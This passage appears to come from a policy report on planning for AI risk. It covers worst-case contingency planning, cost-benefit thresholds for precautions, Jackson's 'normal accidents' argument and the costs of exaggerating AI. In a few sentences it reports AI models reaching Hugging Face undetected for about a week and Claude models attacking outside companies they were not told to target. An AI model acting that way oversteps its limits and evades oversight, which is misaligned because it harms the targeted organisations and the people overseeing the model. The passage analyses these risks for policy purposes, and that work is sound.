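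Worst-case planning carries over to AI more easily than deterrence does. In *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, Chorev and Predd (2025) start from the fact that presidents seldom choose their crises. The attacks of September 11 ended George W. Bush's plan to reduce American commitments abroad, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine ended Joe Biden's hope of stable relations with Moscow. Officials could see many of the trends behind these events but had not planned for the worst forms they might take. Chorev and Predd think AI could force a similar crisis on Washington within the decade.

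Their title overstates their argument. They say that no one can know how AI will develop and ask officials to debate strategies with humility, so they want officials to plan for the worst case without assuming it will happen. They also want the United States to keep competing despite the danger, with steps that would "turbocharge U.S. competitiveness". In the spoken version of his testimony, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025) similarly asked for contingency plans for both loss of control and a surprise Chinese lead.

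In Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026), Chris Krebs, a former head of the federal cybersecurity agency, asked companies whether they could detect an AI system at work in their own networks and whether they could stop it quickly. A plan for loss of control could start with those two questions. CNAS says OpenAI apparently didn't know for about a week that its models had reached Hugging Face.

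The decision rule for precautions shows why such plans needn't wait for a good estimate of the danger. The government's AI testing centre has about $10 million a year, and CNAS cites proposals to raise this to as much as $100 million. Suppose, with invented figures, that a serious AI accident would cost $50 billion and that the extra $90 million would prevent one such accident in ten. The money is well spent if the yearly chance of an accident is above

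$90 million ÷ (0.1 × $50 billion) = 1.8 percent

Officials don't need to know whether the chance is 3 percent or 30 percent, because the answer is the same either way. The IST survey's median estimate for loss of control was 33 percent over ten years, or about 4 percent a year, although many respondents may have had less severe events in mind.

### Unreliable AI as a weakness on one's own side

*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson 2026) comes closest to a net assessment of AI's faults. Brian Jackson, a RAND researcher, borrows the idea of "normal accidents" from the sociologist Charles Perrow. Perrow argued that in complex systems whose parts are tightly linked, small failures combine in ways designers can't foresee, so some accidents are inevitable however good the safety devices are. Jackson expects AI agents to cause many accidents that are too small to be catastrophes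 but whose combined cost will use up much of the earnings from AI.

Jackson measures success by net benefit, meaning what a country gains from AI minus its losses from accidents, misuse and disruption. The first country to develop advanced AI could still be overtaken by one that is better at preventing and surviving accidents. Jackson finds that China's national plans don't treat managing AI risk as a source of advantage, and that the American AI Action Plan hardly does.

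In his illustration, the runner-up's costs are 5 percent lower than the winner's. How much that helps depends on how costly accidents are. The table below uses invented numbers and assumes that AI brings each country benefits of 100 a year and that the winner has a two-year head start.

| Winner's yearly costs | Winner's net benefit | Runner-up's net benefit | When the runner-up's total overtakes |
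| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 80 | 81 | After 162 years |
| 60 | 40 | 43 | After about 29 years |
| 95 | 5 | 9.75 | After about 4 years |
| 104 | −4 | 1.2 | Ahead from the start |

A small advantage in safety decides the competition only if accidents consume nearly all the benefits. When losses from accidents are low, the head start matters far more. Jackson acknowledges that resilience is less important in the better futures, so his argument works best as a case for insurance. A large advantage in safety can decide the competition even when accidents consume less of the benefits. In the second row, a runner-up that cut its accident losses to half the winner's would overtake in less than five years.

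Jackson's approach gives officials who care mainly about beating China a reason to make AI reliable, but it could also make them reluctant to share what they learn. In his worse scenarios, an accident in one country harms others that did nothing to cause it. An American official might protect Americans by helping a Chinese laboratory prevent such an accident, as Danzig recommended, but officials comparing the two countries' strengths could count that help as a gain for China.

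### What overestimating AI would cost

Analysts wasted money by exaggerating Soviet bomber numbers, and they could also do harm by exaggerating what AI can do or how likely it is to escape control. Some precautions are far more expensive than a testing centre. Suppose a six-month halt in AI development would cost $200 billion and prevent half of the expected loss from an accident. If the accident would cost $50 billion, the halt would be a mistake even if the accident were certain. If it would cost $10 trillion, the halt would be worthwhile as long as the accident's probability was above 4 percent. The case for a halt therefore depends on how likely a catastrophe is, which is much harder to judge than whether smaller accidents will happen.

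In August, a few weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Cairncross argued against overreacting. In CyberScoop's *National cyber director lays out White House plans to secure AI* (2026), he said that a regulatory regime would "strangle growth, development, and innovation" and be obsolete within 48 hours. His objection may hold for rules that require particular technical safeguards, but it is less convincing against a duty to report incidents, which would stay useful as models changed.

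Acting on fear of one danger can also make another worse. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) points out that restricting powerful models to governments and trusted parties may help with some risks, while countering the danger of concentrated power calls for wider access. Restrictions can also hurt defenders. After the attack, Hugging Face advised companies to keep a capable model ready to run on their own machines, partly so that another company's safeguards couldn't lock them out in an emergency. Axios reported at the time that the Trump administration was considering a ban on open-source models, which could have made that advice harder to follow.

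Some commentators thought the incidents were overblown. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* asked whether the disclosures were a real worry or marketing, and noted that none of the hacks would have happened without prompting. People had told the models to hack something, and Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. But no one had told them to attack outside companies. METR also took no payment from OpenAI for its investigation, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models.

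Exaggeration could do the most damage by making governments more afraid of each other. Mitre told the Senate that countries' beliefs about whether AGI is feasible, and whether being first to build it brings an advantage, could matter as much as the technology. An analyst who overstates AI's power in order to warn about loss of control might instead persuade officials that they must not let China get it first.
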